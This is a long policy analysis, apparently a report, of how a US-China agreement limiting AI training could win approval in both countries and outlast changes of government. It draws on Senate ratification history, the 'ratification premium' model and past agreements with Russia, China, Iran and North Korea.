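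The president's lawyers could reply that a general-purpose model is no more an armament than a computer is, and that the cap would mainly restrict private companies. A neighbouring section of the same law mentions "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments, which suggests that Congress considered them different. The lawyers could also claim that the rule did not apply because the president was acting under the Constitution, not under an act of Congress. If the cap were a political commitment, they could add that it created no legal obligation.

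The senator has the better case if a binding cap covers military data centres. Exempting them would give the president's lawyers the better case, but it would also leave the same gap in verification as a national security exclusion. An incident channel or a set of shared tests would not limit anything, so neither should trigger the rule.

A court might never settle the question. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges have often found that people who challenge the executive branch over international agreements have no standing to sue. Congress could still refuse to pass the inspection law or pay for the inspectors, leaving the president unable to keep the promise.

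### What Congress must learn about political commitments

Since 2023, the amended Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to report important non-binding political commitments to Congress, as well as binding agreements. Every month, the secretary of state must send the texts to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, with an explanation of the president's legal authority. The department must also publish many of the texts. A non-binding document must be reported if it could reasonably have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing.

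The US-China incident channel should qualify, because the department's rules consider how important a document is to relations with another country. The department has already reported the understanding on military AI. But the law exempts non-binding documents made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exemption might cover the planned memorandum on crisis communications between the American and Chinese armed forces.

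Neither government has published a text of the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. The law requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but does not clearly require the same for non-binding ones, so senators might have no official record of what Trump promised about human involvement in military decisions.

Reports can also arrive late. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office told the department to make them more timely and complete. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, is suing over missing and late texts, and in August a judge allowed the case to proceed. Even a prompt report only informs Congress and does not give it a vote.

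### How China approves an agreement

China's constitution gives the power to approve treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes laws between the legislature's annual sessions. The State Council negotiates treaties, and the president ratifies them after the Standing Committee approves them. A 1990 law requires the committee's approval for some agreements, including political treaties and agreements that conflict with Chinese law. The State Council can approve many others itself.

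An agreement that let American inspectors examine Chinese training records would probably go to the Standing Committee, because it would conflict with China's laws on data and state secrets. An agreement to set up an incident channel probably wouldn't need to go there. Communist Party leaders settle the important questions before the committee votes, so it is not an independent check like the US Senate. But Beijing can use this formal step to delay an agreement. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and still has not ratified it.

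In terms of Putnam's two-level game, the army, the security services and the party commissions largely determine what China can agree to, and the Standing Committee makes their decision official. It is therefore more useful for American negotiators to know whether those bodies accept a draft before Xi Jinping signs it than whether the Standing Committee will approve it.

### Why senators doubt a dove

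Some presidents have found it much easier than others to win two thirds of the Senate. A familiar explanation is that only a committed anti-communist like Richard Nixon could seek better relations with China, because nobody would suspect him of being soft. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) argues that a dove could have done it too, but would have had to make more concessions to win support at home.

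In their model, the president and a few specialist senators know whether the rival is likely to keep an agreement. The senator whose vote will decide the matter does not. Each politician weighs the money saved by cutting the armed forces against the international influence that the cuts might cost:

U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources the country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values influence abroad compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

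Suppose both countries spend 25 per cent of their resources on their armed forces, and a treaty would cut this to 15 per cent. If the rival cheats, it stays at 25 per cent. A dove with g = 0.64 and a hawk with g = 1.44 would value the possible outcomes as follows:

| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Hawk | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

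A dovish president prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because a dove wanted to spend less anyway. A hawkish president prefers it only if the rival complies, so a hawk's signature is good evidence that the treaty is safe, but a dove's is not. Suppose the deciding senator is a hawk who would gain 0.10 from a treaty the rival kept and lose 0.08 from one it broke. That senator should support a dove's treaty only if they think the chance of compliance is above 44 per cent. If they put it at 40 per cent, they would vote against the treaty even if the president knew it was safe.

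A specialist can solve this problem by endorsing the treaty, even in return for a favour. Suppose the specialist is also a hawk, belongs to the other party and would get 0.12 of political benefit from denying the president a success. If the rival will comply, endorsing the treaty leaves the specialist 0.02 worse off, so a small favour is enough. If the rival will cheat, the loss is 0.20, and the specialist will demand a favour ten times as large. Other senators can see the size of the favour, so a small one shows them that the specialist believes the treaty is safe. The dovish president would not grant the large one, because an unsafe treaty is worth only 0.02 more to a dove than no treaty.

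Kreps and her co-authors call the favour a ratification premium. It is usually extra defence spending in an area the treaty does not limit. A new bridge in the specialist's home state would be less persuasive, because the senator would seem to have traded away national security for it.

In the model, doves can win approval but have to make larger concessions than hawks. These concessions grow as the parties move further apart, which gives doves more reason to avoid the Senate by using executive agreements. Military spending might be higher under a dove than under a more moderate president, even though the dove signs a treaty with deeper cuts.

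The premium would be harder to design for an AI agreement. Spending more on bombers did not make it harder to count the missiles that a nuclear treaty limited. But if a president won hawks over by promising the Pentagon large new data centres, inspectors would have more chips to check and China would have more reason to fear a sudden breakout. The model leaves out this problem because it assumes that the rival does not react to the premium. Moscow did not seem to object to the premiums that Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama offered, but Beijing might. Money for conventional forces or for defending networks against AI attacks would interfere less with a training cap.

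### Nixon's easy vote and Carter's search for an ally

| Agreement | President | Main promises at home | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | New submarine and bomber, which Nixon wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Defence spending increase of about 4 per cent | None |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Very little | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation | 71–26 |

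Democrats held a majority in the Senate, but by January 1972 the Nixon administration expected no more than twenty votes against the SALT I agreements. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 to 2. Nixon sent the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons to both houses as an executive agreement, and it passed by 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had demanded new weapons at the last minute, and Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do" this anyway, and Nixon had already requested extra money for Trident. Nixon also backed an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson, the leading Democratic hawk, that called for equal numbers in the next agreement. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, said "they have nowhere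 else to go" of the Republican right during the Moscow summit.

Carter had no such advantage. He had promised to work towards abolishing nuclear weapons and had cancelled the B-1, so hawks already thought he would disarm without getting much in return. Two days after the 1978 midterm elections, Madeleine Albright, then a White House aide, calculated that he would have to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators to ratify SALT II.

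The White House first tried to win over Jackson. It had accepted his protégé, General Edward Rowny, as the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks. But Rowny resigned just before the signing in June 1979, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The White House then tried to win over Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who wanted to run for president, but he also came out against the treaty.

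That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and military expert whom many colleagues trusted. "SALT is incredibly complicated," Senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter. "It hurts your head." Nunn was willing to support the treaty if Carter raised defence spending by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 per cent and resisted in public, partly because he did not want to be seen buying votes while inflation was high, but on 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 per cent.

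Nunn wanted more, and events soon made it harder to win support for the treaty. Reports of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had already alarmed Americans in August. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, and Carter gave up on a vote. Kreps and colleagues argue that he had come close to winning approval. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty by 9 to 6 in November, and Dan Caldwell, a historian of the debate, believes that the full Senate would have approved it in August.

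This fits most of the theory, but the evidence is weaker on two points. The paper's measure of ideology rates Nunn as slightly less conservative than the deciding senator, so he does not match the model's hawkish outsider. It is also hard to tell a painful concession from one a president wanted to make, and Kissinger had reason to claim afterwards that the Joint Chiefs had extracted nothing from him.

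### Two similar treaties with Russia

Bush's Moscow Treaty and Obama's New START make a closer comparison. The Moscow Treaty limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and New START lowered the limit to 1,550. By some counts Bush's cuts were deeper, because New START counted each bomber as a single warhead however many it carried. Neither treaty required the two countries to destroy the warheads they removed.

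Bush's treaty took five months to negotiate and relied on the inspections already in place under the 1991 START treaty. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered. But doves preferred a modest treaty to none, and hawks trusted Bush. The Senate voted 50 to 45 against Kerry's attempt to strengthen verification and approved the treaty unanimously in March 2003. The Senate's conditions, reproduced by the Arms Control Association, included briefings for senators on how the treaty was working.

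Obama needed at least nine Republican votes, and he focused on Jon Kyl, the Senate's second-ranking Republican. Officials contacted Kyl at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion for modernising the nuclear weapons complex. After Republicans made large gains in the midterm elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence.

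Kyl opposed the treaty anyway. Obama kept offering the money and found another endorser in Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who was also more conservative than the deciding senator. Former Republican secretaries of state and General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also supported the treaty. Thirteen Republicans voted for it. Obama needed 65 of the 97 votes cast and got 71.

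The Senate attached a long list of conditions to New START (Congressional Record, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic*, 2010). Before the treaty took effect, Obama had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace American nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, and to seek full funding for two nuclear weapons facilities. If Congress later failed to provide the planned money, the president had to say within 60 days whether staying in the treaty still made sense. The Lawfare commentary *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments* called some of the restrictions on the president unprecedented.

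One condition required the president to certify, before the treaty took effect and every year afterwards, that American satellites and other national technical means, together with the treaty's inspections, were good enough to monitor Russia and give timely warning if it prepared to break out. Every certification after the first had to come with a report, and the first report had to include a long-term monitoring plan. If senators demanded the same for a training cap, the intelligence agencies would need to have a credible way to find hidden data centres before the cap took effect, because the president could not promise to develop one later.

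The comparison supports the idea that senators judge a treaty partly by who signed it. But between the two votes, Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, the parties had moved further apart, and New START had introduced new inspection rules for senators to argue about. Obama also accepted that the nuclear complex needed modernising, so only part of the $85 billion was a concession to win support. And Kyl's decision shows that a president can commit a lot of money and still not get the endorsement.

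### The test ban defeat, the Joint Chiefs and the observers

In 1996 Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Republican leaders held it back for two years and then scheduled a vote at short notice. The White House realised that it would lose and tried to postpone the vote, but Republican leaders did not agree. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Only 7 per cent of Republicans supported it.

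Clinton had offered something like a premium, a well-funded programme for keeping warheads reliable without exploding them. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also supported the treaty. But many senators doubted that the programme would work or that the United States could detect small secret tests. Clinton had no hawkish senator to reassure them like Jackson, who had endorsed a narrower test ban in 1963 that passed by 80 to 19. In 1999 even Richard Lugar, a Republican who had long supported arms control, voted no.

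The generals' support seems necessary but not sufficient for Senate approval. Senators expect it, so presidents make concessions to the generals early, while still deciding what to propose. In 1963, John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not persuade the Joint Chiefs, and he settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests. By the time a treaty reaches the Senate, the generals have often got what they wanted and are willing to support it. An anonymous Pentagon official described their support for SALT II as the result of "a silent bargaining process" with Carter's administration.

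In 1985, Senate leaders created the Arms Control Observer Group, with members from both parties who could visit the talks in Geneva and question the negotiators. They hoped senators would raise objections while the delegation could still address them. The Senate later approved the INF Treaty 93 to 5 and START I 93 to 6.

Those votes do not prove that the group was decisive, because Republican presidents had signed both treaties and relations with Moscow were improving. Kreps and colleagues also point out that senators who help shape a treaty can still demand more once the president has signed it. Kyl, for instance, belonged to the group's successor and followed the New START talks closely.

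An observer group might be more useful for AI than for missiles, because by 1979 Nunn had spent years studying defence and his colleagues knew to ask him about missiles. A senator who had watched inspectors check a data centre, or seen the sensors tested, could give other senators an informed opinion on whether a cap was safe. The Senate could set up such a group before formal negotiations begin, at very little cost.

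### A hawk in Washington and a dove in Beijing?

The theory of the ratification premium considers only one side's leader. In *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), Goldfien found that which pairs of leaders are most likely to end a rivalry depends on whether they face elections. A democratic leader has to persuade voters, who know less about the rival than the leader does and find a hawk more convincing. An autocrat does not need to persuade the public, so the outcome depends on whether the autocrat wants to cooperate, and doves want to more than hawks do.

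| Leader | In a democracy | In an autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Better placed to end a rivalry | Worse placed |
| Dove | Worse placed | Better placed |

The best pair is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. Each also has reason to prefer the other. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred "rightists", because they could do what the left only talked about. A democratic leader can point to an autocrat's friendly behaviour as proof that the rival has changed.

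Goldfien tests the theory on two pairs of leaders who reached agreements. Ronald Reagan had the credibility to win support for arms control at home, while Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep nuclear cuts, let dissidents leave and replaced his veteran foreign minister. By the time Gorbachev came to Washington to sign the INF Treaty, twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably. In the 1970s the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, a lifelong hardliner, persuaded Israelis to give the Sinai Peninsula back to Egypt. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, continued the talks even when his foreign ministers resigned in protest.

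Two successes can show how a hawk-dove pair works but not how often it succeeds, and Goldfien leaves a study of all rivalries to future research. The labels can also be hard to apply. Sadat counts as a dove although he launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973. Nixon's opening to China fits the pattern poorly, because few people would have called Mao a dove.

The theory is only moderately encouraging about a US-China deal on AI. Trump is close to the American leader in the pair most likely to succeed. His tariffs and restrictions on Chinese technology have given him a reputation for toughness, and Republican hawks who disliked an agreement might again have no other leader to support. But he also likes to be seen making deals, and senators who thought he wanted one too much might doubt him as they doubted Carter.

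Xi is harder to classify as a hawk or a dove. He has called for AI to stay under human control and for cooperation with Washington on its risks, but few American officials would describe him as a dove. If he is a hawk, China falls into the theory's less promising category. However, Goldfien is writing about ending a rivalry as a whole, and a narrow agreement to avoid accidents requires less goodwill. Xi could also copy some of what made Gorbachev persuasive. If China opened one of its largest data centres to American inspectors before any agreement required it, American senators would have better evidence of his intentions than his speeches.

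Goldfien may underestimate how much an autocrat has to persuade officials. He argues that senior officials in an autocracy usually know as much about foreign affairs as the leader, so a hawk has no special advantage in convincing them. This is plausible for missiles and borders, but less so for AI, because in both countries the officials with authority tend not to be the people with expertise. Chinese generals who could not tell whether a training cap was safe might look for reassurance from a hawkish colleague who understood it, much as American senators looked to Nunn.

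### What bargaining at home does to an agreement

Leaders may have to change an agreement's contents to win approval for it. Miller (1984) argues in *Politics over Promise* that domestic politics had held back arms control as much as any other obstacle, including verification and Soviet stubbornness. Carter recalled that SALT II took as much negotiation in the United States as with the Soviet Union.

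Miller argues that domestic bargaining weakens an agreement at several stages. Departments first negotiate a proposal that all of them can accept, and those with weapons to protect try to exclude those weapons. Some demand compensation for what they give up. The losers can take their case to Congress or the press and fight again during ratification. Miller concludes that any agreement that survives this process will be modest. Many early treaties banned weapons from places where nobody had put them, such as Antarctica and the seabed. During the decade of SALT, from 1971 to 1980, the number of deployed warheads doubled on the American side and tripled on the Soviet side.

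The ratification premium adds to this effect. A president may weaken a treaty to satisfy the Pentagon before signing it, and then win senators' votes by agreeing to weapons that the treaty does not cover.

Elections also reduce the time available for negotiation. Miller estimated that a new administration loses about a year reviewing the old policy and that the next election can disrupt another, which leaves perhaps two good years in every four. If that pattern holds, 2027 would be the best remaining year for Trump to conclude a difficult agreement, before the 2028 election and the change of president in January 2029.

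Long negotiations also give the technology time to change. SALT II took seven years, and negotiators had not foreseen some of its hardest problems, including cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber, at the start. Negotiators working on AI would have much less time. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, and negotiators propose a cap at four times today's largest run. After two years of talks, the largest run would be sixteen times today's, so a cap that no company minded at the start would require cutting the largest run by three-quarters. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing on a formula for updating the cap, but they would then have to persuade the Senate to approve the formula without knowing what future caps it would produce.

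Miller was too pessimistic about how much an agreement could achieve. Three years after he wrote, the INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and only five senators voted against it. Miller had said that progress required the president, Congress, the public and Soviet behaviour all to be favourable at once. They largely were in 1987 and 1988, but no government can count on those conditions or make them last.

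He also suggested relying more on quiet, regular consultations and on steps each government takes by itself, since neither needs the Senate's approval. The US-China incident channel follows that approach, so Trump could set it up without a vote, but his successor could close it the same way.

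## What makes an agreement outlast the government that signed it?

The channel for AI talks that Washington and Beijing opened in Geneva in 2024 did not survive the next change of US administration. Other agreements between rivals have lasted through impeachments, an economic collapse and many elections. A limit on AI training especially needs to last, because a government that slows down its own companies needs to believe that the other side's next leader will also slow down theirs.

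The table compares eight agreements by their legal form, their funding, the agency in charge and the people who benefited at home.

| Agreement | Legal form | Who paid | Who ran it | Who gained at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China civil nuclear agreement, 1985 | Binding, reviewed by Congress | Buyers of reactors | Energy Department and nuclear regulator | Reactor makers | Held up until 1998, renewed in 2015, restricted since 2018 |
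| Nunn-Lugar programme, 1991 | US law and binding agreements | Congress, yearly | Defense Department | American contractors | More than twenty years in Russia |
| ABACC, 1991 | Treaty | Argentina and Brazil equally | Its own staff | Both nuclear industries | Still working |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Political commitment | Congress for oil, allies for reactors | State Department and a consortium | Few Americans | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
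| US–China laboratory exchanges, 1994 | Official letters | Energy Department | Weapons laboratories | Scientists | Ended in 1999 |
| New START, 2010 | Treaty | Existing defence and diplomatic budgets | State and Defense Departments | Supporters of nuclear modernisation | Extended in 2021, expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Relief from sanctions, not US funds | State and Treasury Departments | Few Americans | US left in 2018 |
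| US–China cyber commitment, 2015 | Political commitment | Almost no cost | Justice and Homeland Security Departments | Companies at risk of theft | Renewed in 2017, in dispute by 2018 |

### Two programmes and one hostile Congress

In the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze its nuclear reactors and eventually dismantle them. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, the country's small working reactor could make about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year. Two larger reactors under construction would have added about 200 kilograms a year, enough for some 50 bombs. In return, the United States promised to organise an international consortium that would build two reactors less suited to making bombs and supply heavy oil until the first was ready.

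Eighteen days after the United States and North Korea signed the 1994 Agreed Framework, Republicans won both houses of Congress. They had played no part in the agreement, but they now had to help pay for it. The State Department had deliberately kept it non-binding so that the United States could respond to North Korea's behaviour. The department pointed out that the text used the word "decided", rather than "agreed", to describe the two governments' commitment to act. GAO warned that such arrangements can pressure Congress to fund something it had little to do with.

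Congress's share of the cost was small, at first about $30 million a year for oil and administration, because South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the $4 billion or more for the reactors. By July 1999 the consortium had delivered 1.9 million tons of oil for about $222 million, according to GAO. At that average price, the 500,000 tons promised each year cost about $58 million. The Carnegie Endowment (1998) reported that Congress was reluctant to provide even $35 million in 1998, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the agreement. For the first three years the consortium often lacked the money to deliver the oil on schedule.

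Congress did not end the agreement, however. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The consortium suspended oil shipments from December, and by January the Congressional Research Service (2003) listed ending the Agreed Framework among the main elements of President George W. Bush's policy. North Korea expelled international inspectors, restarted its reactor and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

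No amount of American funding would have made secret enrichment acceptable, but the plutonium freeze was still valuable. Over eight years it had stopped the small reactor from making perhaps 56 kilograms of plutonium, enough for as many as 14 bombs at 4 kilograms each. Few people in Washington had a stake in saving the freeze while the two governments argued about uranium. A binding text alone would probably not have saved it, because the consortium's contract to supply the reactors was binding and the reactors were never finished.

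The same Congress kept paying for a more expensive programme in the former Soviet Union. In late 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed helping the Soviet Union secure and destroy its weapons. An earlier Democratic plan to spend $1 billion, partly on humanitarian aid, had just collapsed. The Nunn-Lugar version allowed up to $400 million from the defence budget, and the Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8.

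After 1994, Republicans in Congress cut the Nunn-Lugar programme's yearly budget and banned some uses of the money, such as housing for former Soviet officers, but they did not close it. The programme paid for the destruction of missiles, submarines and bombers, and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. American companies did much of the work. The Defense Department could report each year how many weapons the programme had destroyed, which gave Nunn and Lugar a good answer to colleagues who called it foreign aid.

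Nunn-Lugar originated in Congress, with a sponsor from each party. It was also easier to defend because Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, while North Korea was openly hostile. As Russia recovered, it became less willing to let Americans into its nuclear sites. It let the original agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security the following year. The programme had survived several changes of power in Washington, but support in Congress could not keep it going without Russia's cooperation.

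### Selling reactors to China

In July 1985 the United States and China signed an agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China. Many members of Congress suspected China of helping Pakistan build a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), the administration tried to reassure them with promises China had made partly by word of mouth. Representative Edward Markey complained that the American negotiator had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy and that Chinese officials had merely nodded.

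Congress approved the nuclear cooperation agreement with China in December 1985 but attached conditions. Before any nuclear exports, the president had to certify that the United States could make sure China used them peacefully, and that China had given enough information about its policy on spreading nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan never issued the certification. After Chinese troops killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and demanded a further certification.

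Bill Clinton certified China in January 1998, and the agreement came into use in March, almost 13 years after Reagan submitted it. By then China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors, and agreed to cancel a uranium plant for Iran. Congress's conditions gave China a reason to make these changes, but China had others, including better relations with Washington.

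American reactor makers had lobbied hard for the agreement. In 2007 Westinghouse signed a contract to supply four reactors, a sale it valued at $8 billion. A law firm that represents the industry estimated that current contracts supported about 8,000 American jobs directly. When the agreement came up for renewal in 2015, Senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution against it. But the law let a new 30-year agreement take effect unless Congress passed a resolution to stop it, and Congress did not act.

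The US-China civil nuclear cooperation agreement permits trade but does not require it, so later administrations could restrict trade without withdrawing. In October 2018 the United States adopted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (2018), which still favoured exports for existing projects but made many others much harder. The restrictions ended a plan by Bill Gates's reactor company, TerraPower, to build its first reactor in China, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). In 2025, during a trade war, the Commerce Department suspended licences to export some nuclear plant parts, according to Marine Link's *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025). An AI agreement that allowed visits or exchanges of test results but did not require them could similarly stay in force after the two governments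 stopped using it.

### Why the laboratory exchanges ended

American and Chinese weapons laboratories had a much weaker arrangement. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped create it. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he traces its formal authority to a letter a State Department official sent in July 1994. Scientists from both countries would work on protecting nuclear materials, controlling exports and developing technology to verify arms agreements. Officials from six American agencies and offices supervised them.

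The laboratories started slowly, holding workshops from 1996 and beginning joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they demonstrated to officials in Beijing a system for protecting nuclear material. That year, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether China had acquired American missile and space technology. The committee later investigated spying at the nuclear laboratories too.

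The Cox Report said China had stolen information on seven American warheads and that visits to the laboratories helped it identify scientists to target. After newspapers reported the findings in early 1999, the exchanges stopped. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US*, objected that the laboratories had recognised the danger of spying from the start and taken steps to control it, which the committee had not discussed. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained warhead secrets by espionage, but urged a proper assessment of the value of scientific contacts before anyone ended them.

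Di Capua, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Hecker were both defending programmes they knew well. But the government had never clearly assessed the risks and benefits of the exchanges, a failure the Cox Report itself criticised. When the scandal broke, officials therefore had no agreed account of what the United States had gained from the exchanges.

When Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004, a Chinese general demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The demand was partly a matter of pride. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and the country's weapons scientists felt humiliated by the suggestion that they had copied American designs. Barack Obama had said during his 2008 campaign that he supported resuming the exchanges,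 but his administration did not write the letter either.

The exchanges had also been too narrow for the Chinese laboratory. Only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related subjects. Its leaders mainly wanted to cooperate on basic science, which Washington had largely excluded, so they had less reason to give way over the letter.

Civil nuclear cooperation survived the same scandal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept working with its Chinese counterpart, and American laboratories later helped secure radioactive sources at 11 facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Exporters supported the reactor agreement, which had already passed through Congress. But the civil work was also less sensitive than the exchanges, which brought Chinese weapons scientists into American weapons laboratories. Any president would have found those exchanges hard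 to defend after a spying scandal.

An exchange between AI testers could fail in the same way. A single theft of model weights might persuade Congress to end the programme, even if the exchange had not caused it. Officials could decide in advance what visitors may see and keep a record, in a form Congress can read, of what each side has learned.

### Promises that a president can withdraw

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 had a stronger inspection system than most arms agreements but little support in Congress. Iran accepted closer inspections and limits on its uranium enrichment, and the United States, the European Union and the United Nations eased their sanctions. Obama made the deal as a political commitment with Iran and five other powers.

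Two months before the Iran nuclear deal, Obama signed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Congress had passed by large majorities to secure a say. The act gave Congress up to 60 days to consider the deal before the president could ease most sanctions. But Congress could stop the deal only by passing a resolution, which Obama could veto, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house. The votes of 34 senators were therefore enough to save the deal, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 in favour.

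Obama had the support of 42 senators, enough to block a vote on the resolution, while all 54 Republicans and four Democrats were against the deal. The act therefore let a president carry out an agreement that most of Congress opposed. That March, 47 Republican senators had already warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal.

The act also gave opponents of the deal a regular occasion to attack it. The president had to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that easing sanctions served American security. Donald Trump certified this twice in 2017 and then refused in October, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Because Congress had not repealed the sanctions laws, Trump needed no vote to bring the sanctions back when he left the deal on 8 May 2018.

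Critics also objected to the deal's terms. Robert Joseph, a former under secretary of state, argued at the symposium published by Trachtenberg that American negotiators had given up their economic leverage for a one-sided agreement. It did not limit Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and it let Iran continue to enrich uranium. A broader deal might have won more support in Washington, but Iran might not have signed it.

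Few Americans lost money when the Iran nuclear deal ended. Most American companies could not trade with Iran even under the deal, and Boeing, which had agreed to sell 80 airliners to Iran's national carrier, had not delivered any.

Politics in Tehran then made it harder to restore the deal. Conservatives won Iran's parliamentary elections in February 2020. That December, days after assassins killed the country's leading nuclear weapons scientist, parliament passed a law requiring uranium enrichment to 20 per cent. It also required the government to end the extra inspections within about two months if other countries did not lift sanctions. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law but had to carry it out. Joe Biden, who wanted to return to the deal, therefore had only about a month in office before Iran reduced the inspectors' access.

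The United States and China gave up less in their cyber commitment of September 2015. Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. They did not renounce ordinary spying. Ministers from both sides would meet twice a year, and officials would have a hotline for urgent cases.

The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the commitment. At the time, Xi was reorganising the army and fighting corruption, and the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. American pressure and Chinese politics may therefore have done more to reduce the intrusions than the commitment did.

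Trump kept a version of the dialogue, and in October 2017 the two governments said they would continue to observe the commitment. A year later, a senior official at the National Security Agency accused China of breaking it. The commitment had survived a change of president, but no joint body could examine suspected thefts or decide whether a government was responsible. The AI incident channel would face a similar problem, in that new presidents can easily endorse it even after it has stopped being useful.

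### A treaty with an expiry date

New START had the Senate's approval, an inspection system and staff in both countries. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, ten years after it entered into force, but its terms allowed one extension of up to five years. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it on 3 February, two weeks after Biden took office. Biden didn't need another Senate vote, because the Senate had approved the extension clause as part of the treaty.

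The extension of New START in 2021 depended partly on timing. Trump's first administration had wanted a different arrangement that covered more Russian weapons and eventually China. If the treaty had been due to expire three weeks earlier, Trump would still have been president. The extended treaty expired on 5 February 2026, during his second term, and its terms did not allow another extension.

Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno defended letting the treaty lapse. It had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, where Russia has a large advantage, and all of China's. DiNanno argued that China had used the period of US–Russian limits to build up its arsenal at an unprecedented pace. The United States now had to deter two major nuclear rivals under a limit it had negotiated with one of them.

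That is a serious reason to seek a wider treaty, but DiNanno goes too far in saying that the treaty enabled China's rise. The treaty allowed the United States 1,550 deployed warheads. In 2015, four years after it took effect, China had about 250 warheads in total, according to an outside estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites. The treaty did not stop China from building more, but it also removed no obstacle to a Chinese buildup.

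The argument for keeping New START's limits was that the two governments had nothing to replace them with. Putin had offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, but by August the two sides were not discussing one, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. At the end of September, Putin's spokesman complained that talks should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

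Russia was partly responsible for the treaty's decline because it had stopped inspections and data exchanges years earlier. The expiry therefore removed a legal limit that American officials could no longer fully check. Still, each government can now put stored warheads back on its missiles without breaking any agreement. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but it mentions no new limit.

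An expiry date has some advantages in an AI agreement, since a training cap might make no sense after a few years of better chips and algorithms. But negotiators should avoid a date just after an election, when a new government has not yet chosen its officials. They could also let the old limits continue for a fixed period while the two sides negotiate new ones.

### An agency that belongs to both sides

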